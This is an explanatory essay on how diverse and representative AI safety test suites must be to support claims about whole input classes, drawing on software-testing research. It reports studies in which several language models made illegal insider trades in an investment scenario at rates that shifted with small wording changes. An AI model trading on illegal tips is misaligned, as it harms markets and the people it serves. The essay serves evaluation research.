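# Diversity requirements for test suites that claim coverage of an input class

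## What a coverage claim says

A test suite is a collection of test cases, each of which pairs an input with a way to decide whether the system's response is acceptable. Programmers have long used test suites to check ordinary software, and AI developers do much the same. For example, before releasing a chatbot, a company may send it several hundred requests for dangerous or illegal help and count the refusals.

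A test suite is finite, but people usually use its results to make claims about more inputs than it contains. For example, "The model refuses to help with credit card theft" is a statement about every request of that kind, including those that nobody has written yet. An *input class* is the set of inputs that a safety claim is about. A *coverage claim* is a statement that the results on a test suite hold for a whole input class. The credibility of a coverage claim depends partly on how many inputs the suite contains, and at least as much on how those inputs differ from one another and from the rest of the class.

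### 500 prompts about identity fraud

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to know whether its general-purpose AI assistant would help with identity fraud, the use of another person's details to obtain money, credit or documents. A tester writes 20 templates, each requesting one kind of help, such as how to take out a credit card in a relative's name, alter the date of birth on a scanned driving licence, or get past a bank's security questions on somebody else's account. The tester writes 25 paraphrases of each template, for a total of 500 prompts. Each prompt is a single typed message in English, one or two sentences long, that openly states what the writer wants. The assistant refuses all 500. On that basis, the company announces that its assistant never helps with identity fraud.

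The class that announcement refers to is far larger than the suite. It is a *functionally specified class*, meaning that an input belongs to it because of what is requested or would result, whatever the wording or format. The class therefore includes inputs unlike anything in the suite, such as the same credit card question in Portuguese, a request for a program that fills in loan applications from a list of strangers' names, and a fifteen-message conversation whose purpose becomes clear only in the last message.

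### Why nobody can test the whole class

Software testers gave up on testing every possible input long ago. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation text of an international body that certifies software testers, lists the impossibility of exhaustive testing among its seven principles, with an exception for trivial cases. An ordinary program's rules can at least help a tester choose which inputs to try. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (Fontes, Gay and colleagues, 2022) works through the example of a small calculator that classifies people by body mass index. The calculator takes height, weight and age as whole numbers, and its rules change at known thresholds. A tester can therefore pick values on either side of each threshold and have some reason to think that values between thresholds behave alike.

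Language has no such thresholds, and it allows far more possible inputs. If a moderately long request has 40 points where the writer could choose between two wordings without changing the meaning, it has 2<sup>40</sup> versions, about 1.1 trillion. A tester sending a thousand per second would need roughly 35 years to send them all, without trying a second language, an attached file or a different conversation leading up to the request.

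Using the tested inputs to represent untested ones depends on a *uniformity assumption*, which is that if the system passes on one input in a group, it passes on all of them. This assumption can be false if the groups are poorly chosen.

### What a suite can contain

The 25 paraphrases of a single template are *near-duplicates*, inputs that differ only in details. In ordinary software, a repeated test adds almost nothing to a suite. Fontes and colleagues advise against a second test for invalid heights in their calculator because it would exercise the same behaviour as the first. Some researchers want measures for language models to discount repeated tests too. One design principle of *RACC* (2026), a proposal for scoring how thoroughly a set of prompts tests a model's safety, is that synonymous rewordings should not raise the score.

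Near-duplicates also make a suite look bigger than it is. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers who study how AI affects its users, suggests a rough minimum of 1,000 distinct items for simple tests in which the user sends one message. If "distinct" means more than "not word for word the same", the fraud suite has closer to 20 items than 500.

*Structural diversity* is variation in features that may change how the system processes an input, such as form, language, length, context or number of turns. "How do I get a card in my cousin's name?" and "What's the way to take out a card as my cousin?" share few words but have the same structure. Translating the first question into Turkish, or placing it in the middle of a pasted spreadsheet, changes the structure but not the request. The definition includes "may" because nobody knows in advance which features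 affect a given model.

*Coverage* is the share of a class's defined parts, or *cells*, that a suite tests. The standard calculation, given by ISTQB, divides the number of cells that at least one test case exercises by the number of cells the tester has identified. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version for language models, in which a cell counts in full only once it holds a minimum number of examples.

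A coverage percentage is close to meaningless without its list of cells, because the figure depends on how the input class is divided. Suppose the operator divides identity fraud into 20 kinds, one for each template, so coverage is 100%. A reviewer then points out that customers write in ten languages and divides each kind by language as well. The suite now covers 20 of 200 cells, or 10%, although the prompts and the assistant's answers are the same.

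*Representativeness* is how closely the mix of inputs in a suite matches a stated *target population*. The target population is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, that a measured failure rate is meant to apply to. If 30% of the fraud requests that reach the assistant concern credit cards, then about 30% of a representative suite does too. Elsewhere, the term is used loosely. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) starts from 1979 surveys in which the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller found six uses of "representative sample". In one, the sample is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, as in the definition above. In another, the sample only has to include something from every relevant group. In a third, the phrase is an unsupported claim meant to lend weight to a dataset.

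### How diversity, coverage and representativeness come apart

A suite that does well on one of these properties often does worse on the others. Coverage and representativeness, for example, conflict when some kinds of input are rare. Suppose that one fraud request in a thousand arrives inside a pasted document. A representative suite of 500 requests would contain, on average, half of one such request. If the tester draws the 500 at random, there is about a 61% chance that none of them has that form. To cover the form at all, the tester must include more such requests than their share warrants, which makes the suite unrepresentative. Survey researchers oversample small groups and weight them down afterwards, but this requires knowing the true proportions, which an evaluator may not know.

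More data from real use improves coverage of rare forms only slowly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that tests a new model by having it continue the beginnings of past conversations, which closely matches what users were recently doing. According to the paper, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it even once is about one in ten, so a suite that closely resembles real use can still miss the rare form that matters.

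A test suite can also be varied but unlike anything that users send. Truong and colleagues met this problem while building test prompts for chatbots that social workers in American schools use to think through what they have seen in classrooms. They score a dataset separately for coverage, diversity, realistic content and realistic style, and they warn that a set with high diversity and low stylistic realism may have drifted into prompts that no user would write. Developers sometimes accept this mismatch. OpenAI, for example, uses synthetic prompts that deliberately include rare situations, and it cautions that the scores are no guide to safety across all its traffic.

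A test suite can also be diverse without covering the input class, or cover it without being diverse. Five hundred prompts about credit cards, written in thirty languages and a dozen formats, are diverse but leave most kinds of identity fraud untested. A suite with one plain English question for each of the 20 kinds on the operator's list has full coverage of that list but hardly any structural diversity. Anthropic's guide sensibly recommends a set of prompts diverse enough to represent real-world use, but this combines two requirements, diversity and coverage.

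### Three claims that might rest on one result

Which of these properties a suite needs depends on the claim. The operator's safest claim is that the assistant refused these 500 prompts on a certain date. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this kind of claim descriptive. A claim becomes inferential once it extends to cases outside the test, and evaluative once it makes a judgement such as "safer" or "superior". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of educational and psychological testing to machine learning, notes that wider inferences from a score depend on more conditions, any of which new evidence may undermine. The operator might be tempted to extend the claim about the 500 refusals in any of three ways.

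**No input in the class causes a failure.** This universal claim is the literal meaning of "never helps with identity fraud". A single counterexample refutes it, however unusual. No number of passes proves it, because testing can show the presence of defects but not their absence, which is another of ISTQB's seven principles. The best suite for this claim searches for failures across as many structures as the tester can devise, concentrating on those most likely to break the system. It does not need to match the frequencies of ordinary use.

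The fraud suite is a poor search because its 20 paraphrases are so similar, but they are not quite useless. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to harmful prompts that two commercial models nearly always refused, and confirmed by hand that the models answered a small number of the altered versions. Some of those answers contradicted safety claims in the developers' own documentation. When the researchers found no counterexample to a claim, they recorded only that they had observed none, and did not treat the claim as verified. The operator of the fraud assistant could do the same.

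A rate claim is a claim that the failure rate over a stated population is below some figure, for example that the assistant helps with fewer than one in a thousand of the identity fraud requests its customers send in a month. Because it allows some failures, it can be true while the universal claim is false. Testing it requires a representative suite, ideally a random sample from the population. Rare forms then appear rarely in the suite, which is correct because they contribute little to the rate.

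A test result does not by itself establish which population of inputs it applies to. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which introduces the American standards institute's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed questions of a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider set of similar questions. The fraud assistant has a perfect score on the 500 prompts in its suite. The suite is also a fair sample of further paraphrases of the same 20 templates, produced in the same way, but few people care about that population. It is not a sample of the requests that customers send. Even if the templates came from real traffic, the suite's *effective sample size*, the number of independent inputs that would carry as much information, could be well below 500.

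A low failure rate may also still mean many failures when a model is widely used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can respond safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. At one failure in 100,000, an assistant that receives 10 million fraud requests helps with about 100 of them.

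**Model A is safer than model B.** This claim requires that both models face the same inputs under the same conditions and that their scores estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial, where nobody would accept that a new treatment is better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. The suite must also be hard enough to separate the models. If model B also refuses all 500 fraud prompts, the models tie and the suite cannot show which is safer. Anthropic calls this saturation and counts it among the common faults of evaluations. A developer may respond by collecting cases that its earlier models handled badly, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, but the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

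Comparing two models also requires a representative suite, because a peculiarity of the suite can affect one model more than the other. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's fixed questions but not on the wider set of similar questions. Which model is safer can also depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose model A fails on 1% of fraud requests in English and 20% of those in Portuguese, while model B fails on 3% in either language. An English-only suite would favour A, which is the safer model where 95% of requests are in English and the rest in Portuguese, because it fails about 2% of the time overall. But where the two languages are equally common, A fails more than 10% of the time, over three times as often as B.

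## When similar inputs can stand for a class

In the fraud example, the assistant refused 25 paraphrases of one question about taking out a credit card in a relative's name. If it treats all wordings of that question alike, those refusals are good evidence that it would refuse another paraphrase. They are evidence that it would refuse the Portuguese version only if it also treats the two languages alike, and that it would refuse a question about altering a driving licence only if it treats different kinds of fraud alike.

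Near-duplicates can stand for a group of inputs if the uniformity assumption holds for that group. Passing tests on near-duplicates cannot show how far the group extends. To apply the results to more inputs, a tester needs another reason, such as knowledge of how the system works or results on inputs with a different structure. Software researchers have argued since the 1970s about which reasons are good enough.

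### Reliable and valid tests

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart set out conditions under which a finite set of tests would prove a program correct. The conditions apply to the test criterion, which is the rule a tester uses to choose inputs, and not to any single suite. A criterion is *reliable* if the suites that satisfy it either all pass or all reveal a failure. It is *valid* if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one of those suites would reveal an error.

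If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a single passing suite that follows it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passed one such suite but still contained an error. Some other suite that follows the criterion would then fail, because the criterion is valid. But all suites that follow a reliable criterion give the same result, so the first suite would have failed too.

The rule behind the fraud suite allows only short English paraphrases of its templates. Suppose the assistant refuses every English request but helps anyone who writes in Portuguese. Every suite that follows the rule passes, so the rule is reliable, but it is not valid because none of those suites can contain a Portuguese request. Suppose instead that the assistant's only weakness is that it answers one odd English wording of a template in every thousand. The rule is then valid, since a suite could include such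 a wording, but unreliable, since two testers who follow it may get different verdicts. Writing more paraphrases would make a suite more likely to include the odd wording, but it would not detect the Portuguese failure.

Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that their theorem is useful in practice only if a tester can show that a test is reliable. They gave examples in which running every statement of a program, or every path through it, was not enough.

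### Equivalence classes

The usual practical approach is *equivalence partitioning*. The tester divides all possible inputs into non-overlapping groups, each containing inputs the system should treat the same way, and tests at least one input from each group. Hamlet and Taylor's *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) calls a group *homogeneous* if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. Weyuker and Ostrand had earlier called such a group "revealing". In 1991 Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, who derived tests from formal specifications, called the assumption that a group is homogeneous the *uniformity hypothesis*. In their approach, the tester states the hypothesis explicitly, and a passing suite shows that the program is correct only if the hypothesis is true.

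Hamlet and Taylor argue that a tester cannot guarantee uniform groups just by dividing inputs more finely. Their example is a program that takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. A tester might put all equilateral triangles in one group and try sides of 5, 5 and 5. Even if the program answers correctly, it could still be wrong about 7, 7 and 7. To guarantee uniform groups, the tester would have to sort inputs by both the correct answer and the program's actual answer. The program is then correct if the two answers match for every input, but a tester cannot establish that by repeatedly failing to find a mismatch.

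Perfectly uniform groups of inputs would amount to a proof of correctness and make testing unnecessary. With imperfect groups, the tester still has much the same problem of choosing the right inputs within each group. When an untested input later fails, somebody can always point out that a finer division would have separated it from the inputs that passed, but that is not much help before the failure.

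Unlike the triangle program, language models usually generate their answers partly at random. The same prompt may produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next, so even a group containing a single prompt may not uniformly pass or fail. A more realistic uniformity assumption is that every input in a group has about the same probability of causing a failure. Tests on near-duplicates then work like repeated tosses of one coin, and the share that pass helps estimate the pass rate for the whole group.

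A tester can partly check this weaker assumption. If one paraphrase of the credit card question fails half the time and another never fails, the paraphrases are not a uniform group. If all 25 behave alike, the assumption is more plausible for differences in wording, but not for differences in language or format, which the 25 do not include.

### Whether to divide the inputs before testing

Real groups are never perfectly uniform, so a tester may wonder whether dividing inputs is worth the effort. The alternative is random testing, which draws inputs from the whole class without dividing it. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the disagreement over random testing to two textbooks of the late 1970s. Myers called it probably the poorest way to design test cases, while Thayer and his co-authors recommended it for a program's final tests.

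Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated random testing and testing that divides the inputs into groups. In a typical simulation, they used 25 groups and ran one test in each. Each group had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on more than 98% of the inputs. In the other groups, it failed on fewer than 4.9%. Inputs in the same group therefore behaved nearly alike, which should have favoured dividing them. Yet the divided tests found a failure only slightly more often than the same number of random tests, and 32 random tests did as well as 25 divided ones. Since it takes work to divide inputs sensibly, Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing may often be more efficient.

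Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations with different numbers of groups and different failure rates. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as divided testing. They then changed an assumption they thought unrealistic, that failure-prone groups were as large as any others. When they made these groups less likely to receive a random input, the gap widened, and in one setting divided tests found a failure 71% of the time and random tests 48%. Uniformity mattered less than expected. In a further experiment, making the failure-prone groups much less uniform reduced the effectiveness of divided testing by at most 22%. They concluded that dividing inputs helps when it leads the tester to run more tests where failures are likely.

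The chance of finding a failure can depend heavily on where the failures are. If a system fails on a share θ of all inputs, the chance that *n* random tests reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − θ)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the tester divides the inputs into two groups with failure rates θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, and runs *n*<sub>1</sub> tests in the first and *n*<sub>2</sub> in the second, the chance is 1 − (1 − θ<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>1</sub></sup>(1 − θ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*n*<sub>2</sub></sup>.

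Suppose that 95% of fraud requests arrive as single messages, all of which the assistant refuses. The other 5% come at the end of long conversations, where the assistant helps 20% of the time, so its overall failure rate is 1%. If the assistant instead refused every request in long conversations and failed only on single messages, it would have to fail on about 1.05% of single messages to have the same overall rate. The table shows the chance that 100 tests reveal at least one failure in each situation.

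| How the tester uses 100 tests | All failures in long conversations | All failures in single messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single messages | 0% | 65% |
| 100 requests drawn at random | 63% | 63% |
| 95 single messages, 5 long conversations | 67% | 63% |
| 50 single messages, 50 long conversations | over 99.99% | 41% |

The even split is almost certain to expose a weakness in long conversations, because each of the 50 tests on them has a one in five chance of finding it. If the weakness is in single messages, half the tests cannot find it, and a random draw would have worked better. The company in the fraud example tested only single messages, which is slightly better than the alternatives if the failures are there but cannot find failures in long conversations.

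Weyuker and Jeng explained results like these mathematically in 1991. As Chen and colleagues explain, dividing inputs into groups works well when it gathers the failures into a group where they are common. It can work much worse than random testing when the failures are spread thinly over groups that receive few tests. Weyuker and Jeng also proved that dividing is never worse than random testing if all the groups are the same size and receive the same number of tests.

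Chen and Yu later extended this proof to groups of different sizes, provided that each group receives tests in proportion to its size. They also showed that only proportional allocation is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are. The 95 to 5 split in the table is proportional, which is why it does at least as well as random testing in both columns. But when the failures are in long conversations, it raises the chance of finding one by only about four percentage points over random testing, while the even split raises it by more than 36. Chen and colleagues recommend proportional testing when testers know nothing about where the failures are, but say other allocations may be better when they know something. Proportional testing also requires knowing the size of each group, which for identity fraud would in practice mean its share of the target population.

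Even a tester who doesn't know where the failures are can gain from spreading tests out. Gutjahr (1999) showed that dividing inputs into groups and testing each group compares better with random testing when the failure rates are uncertain beforehand, and that earlier comparisons had systematically favoured random testing by treating the rates as known. For example, suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of identity fraud, and for each kind there is an independent 10% chance that the assistant always helps and a 90% chance that it always refuses. One test of each kind has about an 88% chance of finding a failure. Twenty random tests have about a 74% chance, because with repeats they cover only about 13 kinds on average. Paraphrases of a single question have a 10% chance, whether there are 20 of them or 500.

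Chen and colleagues also point out that if each group receives at least one test, the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as the failure rate in the worst group. An assistant that always helps in Portuguese will therefore fail a suite that contains one Portuguese prompt, however rare Portuguese is among its users. In ordinary programs, failures also tend to cluster among neighbouring inputs, which is why some methods choose each new test to be far from earlier ones.

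Hamlet and Taylor still support dividing inputs, despite their paper's title, because they consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they don't appear in ordinary use until it is too late. They propose "suspicion testing", in which testers concentrate on parts of a program they have reason to distrust, such as a routine that has failed before or one written by the project's least experienced programmer. People who test language models have similar grounds for suspicion, such as a format that broke an earlier model or a language that was scarce in the training data.

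Hamlet and Taylor object to what people conclude when such a search finds nothing. One passing test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, and choosing the groups cleverly does not improve that figure much. Dividing the inputs can even make it harder to argue that no failure exists anywhere. To keep the chance of a hidden failure across 20 groups to 1 in 1,000, a tester would have to keep it to about 1 in 20,000 in each group, if the groups are independent. They admit that the model behind this second argument is questionable. The first argument is more secure, and it applies to 100 carefully varied fraud prompts as much as to tests of a payroll program.

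### What near-duplicates are good for

Near-duplicates cover a class poorly, but they are good for finding out what a system responds to. Researchers do this with *contrast sets*, groups of nearly identical inputs whose small differences change the right response. For example, an assistant should answer "How do I freeze my own credit file?" but refuse "How do I unfreeze my aunt's credit file without her knowing?" If it refuses both, it may be reacting to the subject of credit files and not to what the user wants.

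*Metamorphic tests* change an input in ways whose effect on the response the tester can predict. If a change should make no difference, any difference is a fault, even when the tester does not know exactly what the correct response is. For example, replacing the aunt's name should not turn a refusal into an answer.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from sets of prompts that share a task but differ in purpose. Each of the 115 tasks, such as finding a weakness in a computer system, has a prompt with a harmless purpose, one with a malicious purpose and an ambiguous one that could be either. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the prompts to be equally specific and complex, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to filter them, and asked four students to check the results. Because the task stays the same within a set, a change in the model's behaviour is more likely to be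 a response to the user's purpose than to the topic.

For each model, the researchers calculated the share of all responses that were safe and the share of tasks for which all three responses were safe. The two shares can differ considerably. A model that responds safely to 90% of the prompts of each type could give three safe responses on 90% of the tasks if its failures fall on the same tasks, but on only 70% if no two failures fall on the same task. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 gave three safe responses on more tasks, a difference that a suite of unrelated prompts could not have shown.

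Paraphrases can similarly be used to measure whether a model's behaviour is stable. Uppaal and colleagues added four rewordings of every ambiguous prompt and tested 20 models on the resulting sets of five. On average, a model responded safely to all five versions in 53% of sets and unsafely to all five in 21%. In 25% it responded safely to some and unsafely to others. A tester who tried only one version from a mixed set could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other four.

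This directly tests the uniformity assumption on near-duplicates, and the assumption failed about a quarter of the time. That figure probably overstates the effect of wording. Many of the models ran at their default settings, where answers vary between attempts, and the researchers scored only one response to each prompt, so some sets may be mixed by chance. The automated grader's harm scores also differed most from human judgements on ambiguous prompts. Ambiguous requests lie close to the line between what a model should and should not answer, where a small change of wording is most likely to matter, so the openly criminal requests in the fraud suite may well produce steadier behaviour.

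The input most similar to a prompt is the same prompt repeated. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) uses repeated prompts in a method called *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, named after a technique engineers use to make hardware fail quickly. Broadwater gave four models about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of an existing safety benchmark. To imitate ordinary benchmarking, he first collected three responses to each prompt at temperature 0, the setting at which the models' output varies least. He then collected 100 responses to each prompt at the same temperature, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

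With three responses, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure. With more responses, some of these apparently safe prompts failed intermittently, even at temperature 0, and failure rates differed by up to a factor of two among models with similar benchmark scores. Broadwater writes that failure probabilities increased with the number of samples, but if each response is independent and the prompt and settings stay the same, only the chance of seeing at least one failure increases. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, three responses have about a 6% chance of including a failure and 100 responses have about an 87% chance.

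Repeated sampling is therefore useful for any prompt where even a rare failure would be serious, but it does not increase coverage. In the three-response test, a few prompts accounted for most of the failures, and sampling the other prompts a thousand times would not have identified them.

Developers also keep near-duplicates for *regression testing*, rerunning old tests to check that a change has not broken anything. Suppose a user finds that the assistant will explain how to pass a bank's security questions if the request is written as a film script. After fixing this, the developer should try the original script again, along with versions that change the bank, the characters and the plot. If only the original now gets a refusal, the fix was too narrow. Hamlet and Taylor warn that once developers have corrected the faults a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think that passing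 those tests reveals much about the rest of the program.

### A published prompt and its rewordings

Researchers at the Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, have tested how far one prompt can stand for others like it. They used a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in November 2023, in which an AI model manages investments for a company in financial trouble and receives a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip is illegal, and the model should refuse.

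*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, by researchers at Aithos, reports on 36 altered versions of the scenario, each run 300 times on seven models. Some alterations were as small as a new company name. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Similarly superficial changes took three models from never making the trade to making it at least 70% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. The uniformity assumption therefore held for some models on these prompts and was badly wrong for others, and a tester could not have known which from a single version.

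The researchers also noticed that the original, published wording tended to produce more illegal trades than their altered versions. They followed this up in a larger study, which Henselmans and Libert (2026) summarised on the forum LessWrong in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*. The researchers wrote 200 new versions of the scenario, all meant to have the same meaning. Fifty each were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. Each model received every version 100 times.

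Claude Sonnet 4 again refused throughout. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in about 1% of runs on the much shorter versions and in more than 85% on the published prompt. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs on the published prompt, but rarely on the much longer versions and almost never on the much shorter ones. Henselmans and Libert suggest that the published prompt had entered the training data of these newer models, and that they had learned from it the behaviour it was meant to detect.

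Their evidence for that explanation is weak. Claude Haiku 3, which should not have seen the prompt in training, also failed most often on the published wording and on versions of similar length. Aithos' fuller account, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, suggests that for such models, the prompt's combination of length, structure and framing may encourage the illegal trade. If so, the same could be true of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Henselmans and Libert leave the cause open.

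The models also failed on some rewordings of the published prompt. Qwen 3 made the trade about as often on rewordings of similar length as on the original, so its failures seem to extend across similar prompts rather than depend on one exact text. Llama 3.3 also failed often on similar and longer versions, though its results there varied widely. At one point Aithos describes Llama 3.3 as refusing the much longer versions almost perfectly, but Aithos's own results for the model contradict this.

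The versions may also differ in more than wording, because a much shorter account of the scenario has to leave something out. Scheurer and colleagues had already found that details such as the pressure on the model to perform affect how often it breaks the law. If the short versions apply less pressure, they are not true paraphrases. The study also covers only one scenario and one kind of crime, and newer models have since replaced Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it cannot show how common such differences are. Other researchers, using quite different prompts, have found that models fail far more often once the wording no longer contains overt cues that a request is harmful.

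These objections concern why the results differ between versions, but the differences remain. A tester who had used only the 50 short versions would have put Llama 3.3's failure rate at about 1%, whether those versions produced few failures because they were short or because they left out some of the pressure. Running each of them another thousand times would have made that estimate more precise but no closer to the 85% on the published prompt.

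## Defining a class by function and dividing it into parts

The shortest versions of that trading scenario tested the same thing as the published prompt only if they kept everything an input must contain to count as the scenario. The operator of the fraud assistant must likewise decide whether each message a user might send belongs to the class, so it needs a definition that other people can apply without knowing how the assistant responded.

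A class can be defined functionally by what the user requests or by the effect of an answer. Under the first approach, an input might belong to the identity fraud class if it asks for help using another person's details, without permission, to obtain money, credit or documents. Under the second, it belongs if a complete and accurate answer would make such fraud easier. The two definitions classify some inputs differently. "What does a bank ask callers in order to confirm who they are?" fits only the second, because it requests nothing illegal but a detailed answer could help a fraudster. A request for a magic spell that makes a bank clerk hand over a stranger's savings fits only the first, because it asks for help with fraud that no answer could provide.

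The choice affects what counts as a failure. If the assistant answers the bank question in full, that is a failure under the definition by effect and good service under the definition by request. Suppose the operator chooses the effect. It should also state that an input is a whole conversation, including any attached files, because in a fifteen-message conversation there may be no single message that belongs to the class by itself. It then records its decisions on boundary cases, such as these:

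| Input | In the class? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with power of attorney asks how to open an account for her father | No | She has legal authority to act for him |
| A novelist wants a scene that shows, in enough detail to copy, how a character gets a loan in his brother's name | Yes | The method would work equally well outside the novel |
| A victim asks how to find the accounts a thief opened in her name | No | The details are her own |
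| A user asks how to get a card in a cousin's name and does not say whether the cousin agreed | Unclear | The answer depends on a fact that the input does not contain |

The operator can also test unclear inputs, but it should report those results separately. If it decides after testing which of these inputs count, it can make the failure rate look better or worse.

### Circular definitions and definitions by wording

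Defining the class as "prompts that make the assistant help with identity fraud" is circular, because membership then depends on the behaviour that the claim is about. If any such prompts exist, the claim that the assistant never helps with a member of the class is false by definition. If none exist, the claim is true only because the class is empty. The 500 refusals are irrelevant in either case, because a prompt that the assistant refuses is not a member.

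A definition can also be circular in the assistant's favour. If the class contains only requests that the assistant recognises as fraudulent, and the assistant refuses every request it recognises, it cannot fail the test. Testers can introduce the same circularity without writing it into the definition if, after the assistant answers a prompt, they decide that the prompt was not about fraud and stop counting the answer as a failure. Deciding which prompts belong before running the test prevents this, though a different circularity can remain if the same list of harms is used both to generate the prompts and to score the answers.

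A definition by wording avoids this problem but leaves out much of the class. Suppose the operator counts every prompt that contains "identity fraud", "stolen identity" or "fake ID". "How do I take out a credit card in my cousin's name?" contains none of these phrases, and neither does the same question in Portuguese. "I think I'm a victim of identity fraud. Who should I call?" is counted, although the assistant ought to answer it. The operator could truthfully report that the assistant refuses every prompt it counted, but customers would think the claim covers fraud in general.

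### Measuring errors in the membership test

A membership test can wrongly exclude members of the class or wrongly admit non-members. The operator should measure these errors separately, because they affect the claim differently. Excluded members, which may be the unusual ones, are missing from the evidence, while admitted non-members add refusals that are not evidence of safety.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) shows how to check membership by hand. The researchers built a suite of short texts for testing software that detects hate speech, which they defined as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. They trained ten annotators and had five label each of the 3,901 texts independently as hateful or not. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the texts. The researchers removed the other 22 texts and everything else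 made from the same templates, 173 texts in all.

Agreement is high partly because the researchers wrote texts with clear labels and left out disputed types, such as jokes. People labelling real messages would probably agree less often. Five annotators can also agree and all be wrong if they share a misunderstanding.

Automated membership tests are cheaper but can be much less accurate. Software that detects hate speech is a membership test for the class of hateful texts, and HateCheck reports error rates for two commercial products. In December 2020, Google Jigsaw's Perspective correctly labelled 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. As a membership test, it would have excluded about one in ten members and admitted about half of the non-members. A rival product, SiftNinja, recognised 9% of the hateful texts. The harmless texts were unusually difficult because the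 researchers had written them to resemble hate speech, and today's language models interpret text far better than these products did. An operator that uses a language model as a membership test still has to measure its errors, ideally for each language, and on inputs near the boundary as well as obvious ones.

Even a small error rate can matter when members are rare. Suppose the operator wants to collect real fraud requests from 100,000 conversations, and 100 of the conversations contain one. A membership test that finds 90% of them and wrongly admits 1% of the rest would collect 90 fraud requests and 999 harmless conversations. Only about 8% of the collection would belong to the class, so the refusal rate measured on it would mostly reflect how the assistant treats harmless conversations.

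### Functional test suites

Researchers who study language software have built test suites around functions since 2020. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea from software engineering and called their method CheckList. They objected that a single accuracy score does not show where a model fails, and that the usual test data contain the same biases as the training data.

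In CheckList, the tester draws up a table with a row for each capability the model needs, such as understanding negation or coping with typos, and a column for each of three types of test. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline should not make software rate the complaint as more positive. Invariance and directional expectation tests are both metamorphic tests.

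The tester uses templates to fill the table. A template for negation has blanks for the negation, the verb and the thing described, and a program fills them with every combination of options, producing sentences such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". As in the fraud suite, the number of examples grows much faster than their variety.

A model's failure rate can also vary greatly within a single capability. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a RoBERTa language model they had trained to classify text as positive, negative or neutral. It failed on 2.6% of sentences that negate something negative, such as "The food is not poor", but on 95.4% of those that negate something neutral, such as "This aircraft is not private". A tester who had tried only the first kind might have concluded that the model understood negation. The researchers describe CheckList's list of capabilities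 as a starting point that users should extend. In an experiment, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

HateCheck applies the method to a single class, and its creators put more work into choosing the functions. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the researchers added tests for such posts. They kept 29 of 59 possible functions, dropping any that involved images, languages other than English or context outside a single text, and any where people disagreed about the right label.

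Eighteen of the functions cover kinds of hateful text, such as threats, slurs and abuse with altered spelling. The other 11 cover harmless texts that resemble them. The researchers made each harmless text by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example by turning "I hate immigrants" into "I love immigrants". Among these harmless texts, Perspective correctly labelled fewer than 4% of the sentences that reject a hateful idea, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die.

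Most of HateCheck's texts come from 460 templates, many of which have a blank for the name of a group. HateCheck fills the blank with each of seven groups to test whether models treat them alike. One model labelled 34.9% of the texts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. The 25 paraphrases in the fraud suite don't differ in any planned way, so even if the assistant had refused some and answered others, the operator would have learned little about why.

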